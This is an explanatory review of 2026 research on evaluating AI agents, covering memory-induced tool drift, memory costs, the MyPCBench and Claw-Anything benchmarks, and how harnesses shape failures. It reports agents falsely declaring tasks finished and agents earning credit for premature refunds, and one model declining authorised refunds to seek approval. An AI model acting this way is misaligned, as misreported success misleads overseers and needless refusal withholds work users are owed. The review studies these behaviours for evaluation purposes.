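A correct memory can still lead to a bad action. Suppose a user tells an agent that they skim novels because they hate slow books, and later asks it to merge a large product catalogue. The tool has a setting for checking the data, and the agent chooses "quick" instead of "comprehensive" because of what it remembers, even though nothing in the request called for speed.

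Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 such scenarios. They cover five traits, such as impatience and thrift, in seven professional fields, including healthcare and finance. Each scenario runs under three conditions:

- With no memory, the agent receives only basic instructions, the tool and the request.
- With neutral memories, it also receives five or six everyday facts about the user.
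- With biased memories, it receives the same number of facts of similar length, but these reveal the trait.

Each tool has some critical settings, for which a bad value could harm performance, safety, security or legal compliance. Fixed rules count how many of these settings move from their no-memory value to a worse one. If *r* is that number divided by the number of critical settings, then

drift = *r*(biased memories) − *r*(neutral memories)

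If a tool has four critical settings, and biased memories worsen two of them while neutral memories worsen none, drift is 0.5. Subtracting the neutral result removes changes that would occur with any memories in the context. Results are averages over five runs of each condition.

All eight models drifted. Biased memories worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories, a difference of 33 to 78 percentage points.

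The effect depends on both the model and the harness, because the model makes the bad choice only when the harness puts an irrelevant memory in its context. Drift persisted when three memory programs, including Mem0, chose what to store and retrieve. These programs often removed the setting of the user's remark. For example, a program might turn "skims novels" into "prefers quick results", and the model could not then tell that the preference concerned only books.

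These figures describe a worst case, because a language model rewrote each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some memories also contained words that appeared in the tool's settings. When the researchers replaced them with memories of the same trait from other scenarios, which didn't contain those words, drift fell from 43 to 18 points for GPT-5.4 but only from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. We don't know how often drift happens to ordinary users.

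Real tools can produce drift too. The researchers scanned the descriptions of 6,062 public tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. In a test environment that didn't carry out the actions, they caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, a code project that should have been private became public.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from these scenarios, but it kept only 61% of the useful memories in 50 harder cases where relevance was less obvious. Systems score higher on VitaBench 2.0 when they apply preferences that the request doesn't mention, so a developer who improves only that score could make drift worse, and testing for drift as well would be safer.

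### When memory repays its cost

Mishra and Mishra measured both the price of memory and its effect. Their tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user states a fact in one session, may revise it in another, and later makes a request that depends on it. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the agent has to issue the right amount in a later session.

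An agent's score improves only if it makes the required change during the final session. The researchers added this rule after some agents issued refunds too early and later received credit for them.

The table shows the cost per session on simple customer-support tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. The last column covers harder tasks, in which the fact had changed, and gives the range across three models and three fields:

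| Memory | Cost per session | Success after a fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00046 | 0–5% |
| Store of extracted facts | $0.00066 | 70–100% |
| Retrieved passages | $0.00073 | 30–95% |
| Rewritten summary | $0.00095 | 80–100% |
| Full history | $0.00126 | 100% |

The fact store and the summary replace old values, so the agent rarely has to choose between conflicting values such as Bristol and Glasgow. Retrieval leaves that choice to the model, and the results vary widely. In the pilot study, combining a fact store with retrieval did worse than using the fact store alone because the retrieved passages brought back the old values.

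The break-even value is how much a successful task must be worth for memory to pay:

break-even value = extra cost per task / increase in success rate

On the simple customer-support tasks that depended on an earlier fact, the fact store raised success from 0% to 100% for an extra $0.0002 per task, so it pays for itself if a completed task is worth more than that. If only one task in a hundred depended on an earlier fact, a completed task would have to be worth more than about $0.02, which is still very little for most businesses.

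The choice of memory design matters more than whether to have memory at all. Full history was very accurate on updated facts, but the best design in each field gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar. These tests used only four to six sessions. Over years of conversation, the full history would become far more expensive and eventually outgrow the context window.

The details of a memory design can matter as much as its type. Mishra and Mishra first used hand-written rules to extract facts for the fact store. When they replaced the rules with a language model, success on IT tasks that required several facts fell from 100% to 40%. Developers should therefore test the particular fact store they plan to use, even if they have read that fact stores perform well.

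A failed task also doesn't always mean that memory failed. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the refund tasks when given the full history, although it remembered the amounts. It sometimes declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval because the records showed only that the customer had claimed the amount. Many companies would want that caution, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

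Dedicated memory systems can also slow an agent down. In MemoryArena, GPT-5-mini took an average of 74 seconds per step with the full history and between 99 and 133 seconds with a dedicated memory system. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found that none was best at everything. Highly structured stores took far longer to build and search, without consistent gains in accuracy to match. Two of the paper's authors work at MemTensor, which develops memory systems, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

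Zhou and colleagues also found that using the original long text still worked better than most memory systems for questions that depend on time, such as how long Priya lived in Bristol. A developer could keep the original conversations for such questions, because a summary might discard the dates. Everyday requests, such as dinner orders, could use a short summary or fact store, which would avoid rereading years of chat each time.

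## Combining web, files and personal history in MyPCBench

A web search benchmark puts the evidence on the web, a private-file benchmark puts it in folders, and a memory benchmark puts it in old conversations, so the agent doesn't have to work out where to look. A person who asks an assistant "When do I fly to Chicago?" doesn't specify a source. The booking PDF and the calendar might both show Thursday, while an unread email shows that the airline has moved the flight to Friday. An agent that opens only the PDF can give the wrong day even if it reads the PDF correctly. WorkSurface-Bench tested whether agents could choose the right source among office documents, but its agents only answered questions and didn't book, buy or send anything.

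### A desktop for Michael Scott

*MyPCBench*, released in June 2026 by Jang, Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, puts web accounts, files and personal history on one Linux desktop. The desktop's fictional owner is Michael Scott, who manages a branch of a paper company in the American sitcom *The Office*. His browser is already logged in to 17 imitations of well-known web applications, including Gringotts for the bank Chase, HooliMail for Gmail and Dinoco for the airline Delta. His home folder contains meeting notes, expense reports and boarding passes. The environment holds about 42,000 records, including 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events and 10,746 page visits in the browser history.

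To write the tasks, the researchers started with 2,749 requests from a Discord server for OpenClaw users. They dropped duplicates, requests that needed other applications, and requests that no simulated desktop could fulfil, such as phoning the user's mother. They rewrote the rest to fit Michael's data, which left 184 tasks, 68% of them involving more than one application. A coding agent drafted the rubrics, and at least two researchers reviewed each task.

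### How one event leaves matching records

If a language model generated Michael's calendar, bank statement and inbox separately, they would contradict each other. The calendar might put a trip in May while the bank statement shows the hotel charge in March. A question about the date would then have two defensible answers, and a grader that accepted only one could mark a careful agent wrong.

MyPCBench avoids this by defining each event once, in a file that describes the persona. One entry is a dinner with Holly at Cooper's Seafood House at 7:30 p.m. on March 28, 2026. Several small programs read this entry, and each writes the records for its part of the desktop: a restaurant reservation, a bank charge, a calendar event, a panicked message asking Jim what to wear, and a browser search for romantic restaurants. A trip to Philadelphia produces an accommodation booking, two bank charges, two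 boarding passes, a calendar entry, three emails and some chat messages. The applications also stay linked during a run. If an agent orders food, the charge appears at the bank and a confirmation arrives by email.

The rubric can therefore require a particular answer without prescribing how the agent finds it. The persona file also has a section of deliberately planted contradictions, which test whether an agent reads all the sources. The rubric's author can know in advance which source is right.

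But matching records also make it easier to choose a source. The date of the Philadelphia trip, for example, is in at least three places. Every agent also receives a list of the 17 applications with a short description of each, and four of the six example instructions from Jang and colleagues name an application to use. MyPCBench is therefore a better test of whether an agent can work across sources than of whether it can find out which sources matter.

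### Can Michael afford both holidays?

In one of the tasks that name no application, Michael has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados about four weeks apart and asks whether his credit card can cover both. An agent would probably look up the flights in Dinoco, the accommodation in the copy of Airbnb, and the card's balance and limit in Gringotts. It also has to find out which costs are already on the card.

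As an invented example, suppose the limit is $10,000, the balance is $7,000, and the trips cost $2,000 for Jamaica and $2,500 for the other. Adding both trips to the balance gives $11,500, which is over the limit. But if the bank statement shows that Michael has already paid for Jamaica, the balance includes that trip, so the total is $9,500 and he can afford both. An agent could read every number correctly and still count Jamaica twice. It can avoid this only by matching the booking to the bank charge, which is possible because both records come from the same event.

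An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grades each rubric item separately, using the instruction, the list of actions and all the screenshots. Each task has 3 to 13 items. The *rubric score* is the weighted share of items passed. A task is *perfect* if every item passes, and the share of perfect tasks is the main measure.

The emphasis on screenshots can penalise an agent whose work doesn't appear on screen. In one run, a Claude model examined a project board by sending requests directly to the board's server. The judge failed it on one item because it never opened the three projects on screen, though a user who only wanted the information might not have minded.

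Jang and colleagues rely on an earlier comparison of this grading method with human judgement, made for a different benchmark. Scripted graders make mistakes too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the grader had rejected a good result. They didn't examine runs marked as successes.

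### Scores that changed within a month

Each model ran in its own provider's computer-use agent, which controls the desktop through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Every agent could also run shell commands. Agents were limited to 100 model calls per task, and the published scores come from one run of each task. The July figures below come from Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official leaderboard.

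| Model | Perfect tasks, June | Perfect tasks, July | Rubric score, June | Rubric score, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 58.2% | 81.8% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 50.5% | 65.4% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 45.1% | 54.1% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 23.9% | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 7.6% | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 24.1% |

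Opus 4.6 is first in both months, but its lead over GPT-5.5 in rubric score shrank from 28 points to less than two. The leaderboard doesn't explain the changes. The average number of steps stayed the same for the Claude and Qwen models, so the team may have regraded those models' old runs. It changed for both OpenAI models, which suggests new runs.

Two systems scored higher than Opus 4.6 in July. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 62.0%, and Qwen-CUA, a system trained for computer use, reached 58.7%. Both could take up to 200 steps, and neither had a shell. Both leaderboard scores come from the paper *Qwen-CUA* (2026). Opus 4.8 completed seven more tasks than Opus 4.6, but it had a different step limit and different tools, so the improvement may not be due to the newer model. The July leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

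The June rubric scores also differ by type of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single limited action | 64 | Send Pam $100 | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Several coordinated steps | 48 | Revive a fan club by email and plan an event | 76.6% | 32.5% |
| Reconciling sources | 25 | Check whether the card can cover both trips | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| Totals and reports | 23 | Rank the people who receive Michael's money | 81.9% | 34.5% |
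| Looking up a fact | 13 | Find his airline loyalty tier | 83.8% | 61.2% |
| Inferring a habit | 11 | Work out his usual tip | 94.7% | 59.1% |

Only 25 of the 184 tasks are mainly about reconciling sources, and some of those involve hypothetical plans rather than contradictions. A system could therefore handle conflicts between sources badly and still get a good overall score.

### More applications and longer runs

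Every system did worse on tasks with seven or more applications than on tasks with one. These are the June rubric scores for five of the six models:

| Applications | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 87.4% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| 2–3 | 72 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| 4–6 | 31 | 79.8% | 61.8% | 32.6% | 36.2% | 33.0% |
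| 7 or more | 22 | 67.9% | 54.1% | 19.5% | 16.6% | 28.3% |

Opus completed 66% of the single-application tasks perfectly, but only 36% of the tasks with seven or more applications. GPT-5.5 completed one of the 22 largest tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini and the Qwen models completed none. Perfect scores would probably fall with task size anyway, since a bigger task tends to have more items to fail. But the rubric scores, which give partial credit, also fall, so the systems complete a smaller share of the work on bigger tasks.

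Opus was still completing more tasks as it approached 100 steps, so a higher limit would probably help it. The OpenAI models gained little after about 60 steps, and the Qwen models gained little after 25.

The judge's explanations suggest why. Agents failed 354 rubric items by declaring the task finished too early, and the two OpenAI models account for 235 of these. Agents failed another 323 because they never opened a required application. One agent visited nine applications but not the restaurant site where it was supposed to book a table. Agents failed 129 items by giving up after an error or a slow page, and only 31 by inventing a fact about Michael. Opus, by contrast, completed a plan for Michael's office awards across ten applications in 99 steps.

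Tasks with many applications probably also take longer and require more documents, messages and bookings. Any of these could cause the drop, so these results don't establish that the number of applications itself makes a task hard.

### A hint worth as much as the gap between two systems

MyPCBench gives all six models the same two basic tools but doesn't run them all in the same harness. The OpenAI and Qwen agents, but not the Claude agents, received a short hint to use the shell for reading data and the visible desktop for carrying out the request.

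Giving GPT-5.5 a shell lowered its rubric score by about 24 points without the hint but raised it by 3.6 points with the hint. The hint, a few sentences of instructions, therefore made a difference of almost 28 points, as much as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus in June. The 24-point figure is approximate and comes from a preliminary run.

The harnesses also differed in their tools and in how they counted work. Claude had an extra tool for editing files. It took one action per model call, while the OpenAI and Qwen agents could take several, so they could take more actions within the same limit of 100 calls. The researchers built the 17 web applications with Anthropic's Claude Code, which might have made them easier for Claude to use, though nobody has tested this.

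Readers can use the scores to choose among these six systems for this kind of desktop, but not to rank the models, because no model ran in another company's agent. Opus and Sonnet shared a harness, so comparing them comes closest to comparing models. Opus completed 30 more tasks than Sonnet in June but 14 more in July, and the July difference could be due to chance.

Agents can be tested in several harnesses even when the workspace is personal and messy. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, which ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in November 2026, with a score of 62.5%.

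### Changing one difficulty at a time

*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses *controlled pairs* to study what makes a task hard. The two tasks in a pair share a goal but are meant to differ in one source of difficulty. The first version, from April 2026, has 30 tasks and five such pairs. The difficulties include depending on several services, starting from a faulty state, and inferring something the request leaves out.

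In one pair, the easier task is to buy a washing machine from an online shop. In the harder one, the agent first has to find the product's specification in an email. Suppose a system succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at the easier task but only 8 of 20 at the harder one. Trouble with the shop alone can't explain the drop, because both tasks use it. The developer can then work on how the agent finds information in email and uses it in the shop.

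In some of the five pairs, the tasks differ in more than difficulty. In one pair, both tasks involve repairing a web project with conflicting software versions. The harder one has worse conflicts, but it also requires the agent to open the finished site in a browser and extract a piece of data, so a system could repair the project and fail only at the browser step. Another pair arguably contains two different jobs, since the easier task is to create a skill and the harder one is to find and update every skill that depends on a changed one.

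Long and colleagues also argue that difficulties compound when they occur together. Testing this would take four versions of a task: one with neither difficulty, one with each difficulty alone, and one with both. If an email step and a vague request each lowered success by 20 points, but together lowered it by 60, that would be evidence of compounding. The five pairs don't include such a set, and the paper's first version reports no scores for the pairs.

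*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), a newer benchmark, applies the same idea to long projects and does have results. Chua gave agents some subtasks both on their own and within a complete everyday project, with the same grading criteria. The agents did substantially worse within the projects. This comparison is better evidence that long projects are hard than MyPCBench's, which is between different tasks. It doesn't show whether agents lose track of what they are doing or early mistakes spoil the later steps. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a fuller one, and no system finished a whole project.

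### Three months of activity in Claw-Anything

*Claw-Anything* (May 2026) gives an agent more personal data than MyPCBench does. Its 200 tasks come with application data and more than three months of activity logs, averaging about 192,000 words per task. Tasks involve ten services on average, and 50 of them also require an Android phone.

Each simulated life begins with a short persona, such as a civil engineer working on construction projects in Saudi Arabia. In every round, the software picks an everyday event or a distraction. A language model adapts it to the persona and writes the resulting emails, calendar entries and logs. At certain points, the model also writes a task, a grader and a reference solution. People then checked the 200 tasks in the benchmark.

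The researchers designed some events to create conflicts between sources. For example, an official status page might show normal conditions while a recent group message reports a closed road. The agent has to find the message, judge whether its sender is reliable, and check it against another source, such as live traffic data. Success fell as the researchers added more conflicts or more irrelevant events. Wider access can therefore hinder an agent as well as help it, much as stored memories can distort its choices.

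Removing the activity logs reduced success on tasks that used them from 21% to zero. Since these tasks depended on the logs, this mainly confirms that the agents couldn't guess the answers.

All the models ran in the same harness, OpenHarness. GPT-5.5 passed 34.5% of tasks on average and 20.0% in all three attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 31.8%. On the 150 tasks without a phone, they scored almost the same, at 40.2% and 40.0%. On the phone tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 17.3% and Opus 7.3%. In MyPCBench, which also requires work through a graphical interface, Claude was ahead when run in Anthropic's own agent. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a direct reversal of the order, but it is another reason not to read MyPCBench's table as a ranking of models.

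Changing how OpenHarness supplied tool instructions did reverse the ranking of GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-27B. When the context contained full instructions for every tool, GLM-5 passed 29.3% of tasks and Qwen passed 24.7%. When the agent received only brief descriptions and had to request the full instructions, GLM-5 fell to 14.0% and Qwen to 23.7%.

*Claw-Anything* also scores unprompted help separately. In these *proactive* tasks, the harness wakes the agent from time to time, and the agent has to notice what the user needs and recommend something. Agents passed 6.7% of these tasks, compared with 25.9% of tasks with an explicit request. A combined score would hide this weakness. However, the paper doesn't report how often agents made useless suggestions, which matters because an agent that interrupted constantly might catch most of its user's needs.

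### What one persona leaves out

MyPCBench's 184 tasks all concern one American office manager, Michael, and the way he organizes his life. In HippoCamp, accuracy differed greatly between personas' files, and adding more tasks about Michael wouldn't reveal such a difference.

Michael is also a famous character, and models' training data almost certainly includes material about *The Office*. That material doesn't include his simulated bank balance, but it may help models identify his friends and colleagues, such as Pam and Holly, which could make his messages easier to search. The desktop, tasks and rubrics are public too, so developers could tune an agent to this one man's data, even unintentionally.

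*Claw-Anything* uses several personas, though a language model wrote most of the details of their lives. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives the same task to many simulated users, each with a profile of 37 attributes, who phrase the request and rate the result. It cites a study with 451 people that found that simulated users were wordier than real ones, were more polite, and gave more complete information at the start.

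Michael's desktop in MyPCBench resembles a real person's computer, but a failure there can have many causes. LiveClawBench's controlled pairs make the causes easier to narrow down, but there are only five, so they cover few of the things people ask assistants to do. A developer could use MyPCBench to find the tasks on which a system fails, then build controlled pairs from those tasks.

MyPCBench generates the contents of every application from one file, so researchers could fairly easily create two versions of Michael's desktop that differ only in whether an airline email contradicts the calendar. They could then repeat the test with a second persona and keep that persona's data private. Generating the new desktop would take only a new persona file, but people would still have to write and check the tasks and rubrics.

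## Errors and preferences that follow an agent's design

If an airline's page lists flights by departure time and a harness passes only the first ten to the model, its agents will tend to book early flights, whichever model they use. Someone who looked only at the bookings might conclude that the models prefer early departures, although the models never received the later ones.

A *design bias* is a pattern of errors or preferences that persists in a harness or product when the model or the task changes. It doesn't necessarily lower the average score. For example, a harness that makes agents stop too early can solve as many tasks as one that makes them carry on too long, even though the first leaves work unfinished and the second spends money on unnecessary steps.

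To show that a harness has a design bias, researchers need to run the same models in different harnesses. The pattern must appear with at least two models in one harness and less often in another. Otherwise, it may be something that current models do in any harness. The pattern must also exceed the variation between repeated runs and still appear with a different grader.

The unexecuted actions described earlier in Pi and Codex CLI were seen only with Kimi, so they don't qualify as errors that follow an agent's design. The earlier finding that irrelevant memories altered tool calls is a better case because it held for all eight models tested, though the effect seems to occur with stored memories in general rather than with one product.

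Small tests easily produce false patterns. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four harnesses on simulated customer service, running each with three models on 15 tasks, once per task. ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, came last with all three models. The largest gap between harnesses for any model was four tasks, and repeating the run for one pairing of harness and model changed two of the 15 results.

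### How three coding harnesses fail

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each of the six model-harness pairings attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of those differences could be due to chance.

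The types of failure differed more. A script sorted the runs as follows, with some categories merged here:

| Harness and model | Solved | Stopped without declaring the task finished | Wrongly declared it finished | Ran out of time or turns | Crashed or failed to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 23 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 17 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 25 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
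| OpenCode, MiniMax | 22 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 25 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax | 21 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Vats and Golev call these patterns "fingerprints" of the harnesses. In their reading, Goose honestly gives up when it is stuck, OpenHands accepts plausible but wrong solutions, and a user can trust OpenCode when it reports success.

The labels don't support such a strong conclusion. A run counts as "wrongly declared finished" only if the agent called a "finish" function. In many harnesses, an agent ends a run just by replying to the user, so the run can't get this label even if the agent falsely claims success. If Goose and OpenCode work this way, their zeros don't measure honesty. OpenCode also had no turn limit in this experiment, so it could run out of time but not turns.

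Merging the two kinds of voluntary stop removes most of this problem. OpenHands agents stopped voluntarily in 36% of failed runs with Qwen and 31% with MiniMax, compared with 60% and 57% for OpenCode, and 74% and 45% for Goose. So OpenHands seems to keep agents working until something else ends the run, with either model. Goose's pattern depends more on the model, since MiniMax ran out of time or turns 15 times with Goose and Qwen only four times.

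OpenCode reportedly used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, but this gap may not reflect the agents' designs because Goose's figures are suspiciously low. They work out to about 13,500 tokens over 18 turns for an average run with Qwen, or 750 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn in OpenCode. A harness normally sends the instructions, tool descriptions and history again at every turn, so 750 tokens can hardly be the full count. Goose's total may cover only the latest call.

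Vats and Golev say token accounting may contribute to the ratio, but they treat the ratio as robust. Comparing OpenCode with OpenHands is safer because both report their totals in the same format. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen, and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

Even a real difference in token use between harnesses may depend on the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

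### Which failures a harness can cause

*It's Not the Capability* (2026), a small coding study, found a clearer harness-linked error. It tested models in a light harness and in two with heavier instructions about procedure and format. In the heavier ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B failed 26 times, and 25 of those failures were replies in the wrong format. The models typically added an explanation where the harness accepted only the answer. By contrast, smaller models often changed the wrong file, even in the light harness.

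Switching harnesses can also replace one error with another. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model acted too early in 66% of runs in the harness ZCode. In another harness, Inspect, it acted too early in 29% of runs and took no action in 37%, so the overall failure rate barely changed. Harness effects in the study depended strongly on the model, so other models may not show the same pattern.

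There is also substantial evidence that agents with different designs fail in similar ways. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used an LLM judge to label 6,028 trajectories from 45 benchmarks. Three leading models each ran in their maker's harness and in a shared one. The most common failures in every combination were wrong facts, programming errors and changes that broke hidden tests. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that the same failures recurred on research tasks across eight pairings of model and harness.

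These findings are compatible if harnesses mainly affect how a run proceeds and ends. A harness can make an agent stop early, exceed a limit or return the wrong format, but it has less influence on whether the model knows a fact or writes a correct algorithm. Studies that count only how runs end will therefore find much larger differences between harnesses than studies that count only wrong facts and bugs.

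### Products for work, life and study

*AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), published in January, tested four finished products on 104 everyday tasks, such as planning a conference trip or rearranging a floor plan to satisfy a list of constraints. It describes ChatGPT-Agent as the best productivity tool, Manus as the best life assistant and Genspark as the best learning partner, based on these scores:

| Product | Work (62 tasks) | Life (18 tasks) | Study (24 tasks) |
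|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-Agent | 72.18 | 69.67 | 59.29 |
| Manus | 70.27 | 73.40 | 64.41 |
| Genspark | 71.86 | 67.85 | 71.19 |

The work ranking is not good evidence of specialisation, because less than two points separate the three products. The benchmark gives no error bars, but if a product's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two products has a standard error of about 5 points on work, 10 on life and 9 on study. The true values would be somewhat smaller, since all products attempted the same tasks. The life ranking could easily be due to chance too. Genspark's 12-point lead over ChatGPT-Agent on study tasks is suggestive, but it is the largest of several gaps, and chance is more likely to produce a gap that large among several comparisons than in a single one.

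The table doesn't match the benchmark's main results either. Genspark's overall score of 63.5 is lower than its score in each of the three areas. An average can't be lower than all the scores it combines, so the two sets of scores must come from different tasks or different scoring.

A pattern that looks a little more promising is that Genspark scored 69.1 on tasks with files and 55.1 on those without, while Manus scored about 64.5 on both. Genspark's advantage on tasks with files would be useful to know about if it held up on new tasks, but ChatGPT-Agent and the fourth product, MiniMax-Agent, also scored about ten points higher with files, so those tasks may have been easier for most agents.

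*AgentIF-OneDay* attributes the products' differing strengths to their frameworks and to what each company optimises for. The experiment can't show this, because the products differ in both model and harness and the benchmark doesn't identify the models. If Genspark used a model that is good at explaining things, it would do well on study tasks in any harness, and it could lose that strength if the company changed the model.

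Someone choosing a product needs to know whether the pattern will last, but not what causes it. Repeating the test on new tasks a few months later would show whether it does. Finding the cause would require the company's help, such as running the same product with two different models. The published scores date from December 2025 and may no longer describe any of these products.

### Five settings and 432 configurations

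An agent's behaviour also depends on settings that its operator can change. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five of these settings in one harness. The agent had to solve tasks from astronomy and genomics, usually by finding and operating a published specialist model. The team tested all 432 combinations of settings on four tasks, with five runs of each combination.

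For the three tasks on which the specialist beats the language model, the score is the share of the gap that the agent closes:

share closed = (agent's score − language model's score alone) / (specialist's score − language model's score alone)

For example, the specialist scored 0.746 on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a gene's transcription begins. The language model alone scored −0.030, no better than guessing. The agents averaged 0.625, closing 84% of the gap between the two.

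The table shows how far the average share moved between the levels of each setting, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs:

| Setting | What changed | Promoters | Galaxy distances | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | From nothing extra to a full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | Three sizes of Qwen3.5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None, discarded or kept | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
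| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to verify | From none to "don't submit unless convinced" | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The amount of information in the prompt had the largest effect on every task, but the highest level was a complete recipe for the task. On galaxy distances, every completed run with that recipe matched the specialist, while about 90% with no extra information did no better than a trivial guess. So the comparison partly measures how much of the solution the prompt already contained. It is still useful to an operator, because writing down the procedure also made the runs cheaper and shorter.

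The settings' order of importance changed with the model, so it isn't a property of the harness. With Claude Sonnet 5 in the same harness, the time limit mattered most on all three tasks, followed by information. More time can also lower scores. With no extra information on galaxy distances, the Qwen agents' average score fell as the limit rose from 5 to 20 minutes, perhaps because they pursued a wrong approach for longer.

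About 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, even after Wiedmann and colleagues excluded runs that did no better than a trivial guess. By that estimate, a single run's score depends more on chance than on the configuration. Averaging five runs reduces the share due to chance to about 19%, which is still enough to produce a false pattern when someone compares hundreds of configurations. The share due to chance may differ in web and file tasks.

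### Asking for a check and providing one

Adding "check your work" to a prompt, as operators often do, had almost no effect in these experiments. The share of runs that checked the answer against a reference rose from 19% with no request to 22% with the strictest request. About three quarters of runs checked only the format.

The team then gave two models, Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, a tool that scored their current answer. The share of runs with a reference-based check roughly tripled regardless of the prompt, partly because calls to the new tool counted as checks. Average scores rose with both models on every task, and so did costs. The higher scores show that the agents also used the tool's results.

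This is one of the better-supported design effects, because it appeared with two models from different companies. However, the tool was unrealistically good because it compared the answer with the solution, and a real task such as booking a user's flight has no answer key. A harness could instead provide a function that reads the reservation back from the airline and compares it with the request. Agents would probably use such a function more reliably than they follow an instruction to double-check, but the experiment didn't test this.

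The fourth task consisted of multiple-choice questions about astronomy, and in every setting the agents preferred to use the specialist provided, AstroSage. The language model alone answered 97% of the questions correctly, while AstroSage answered 67%. The agents averaged 69% because they used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, even when the prompt didn't mention it. Giving them a recipe for running AstroSage lowered accuracy further, to 62%.

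The harness may be partly responsible. Its instructions to rely on authoritative sources instead of guessing are usually good advice, but they could discourage an agent from trusting what it already knows. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 68% on the same questions, so it probably used AstroSage as well. However, all these runs used the same harness, and the models themselves could equally be inclined to use whatever tool is available. Running the same task with different instructions would help to distinguish the harness's effect from the models' own preferences.

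### Adding tools, skills and helpers

A harness also changes as its developers add features. In *EvoHarnessBench*, a mostly Salesforce team (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these additions make agents fail at tasks they could do before. The benchmark adds tools, skills or specialist helper agents in three to six stages and never removes any. At each stage, a fresh agent repeats the earlier tasks with the larger set. Because the model stays the same, the team attributes any loss to the harness and calls it "harness-induced forgetting", although nothing is forgotten in the usual sense.

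The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers office work, including email, calendars and shared files. Agents' Last Exam contains difficult professional tasks that use specialised software.

The largest reported losses are 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for helpers. These are relative changes, so a fall in the pass rate from 10% to 9% counts as a loss of 10%. The figure for helpers comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the system passed about five of roughly 100 test tasks, so a 34.7% loss is one or two tasks. Repeating the test with an unchanged set of helpers would show how often a loss of that size happens by chance.

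More tools helped on average. With GPT-5 in a ReAct harness, the pass rate on office tasks was 26.0% when the agent had only the tools that a task required and 30.2% when it had the whole catalogue, a difference of about 19 tasks out of 454. The agent used almost three times as many tokens with the whole catalogue. Similarly, in WorkSurface-Bench, hiding seemingly irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5.5's answer score.

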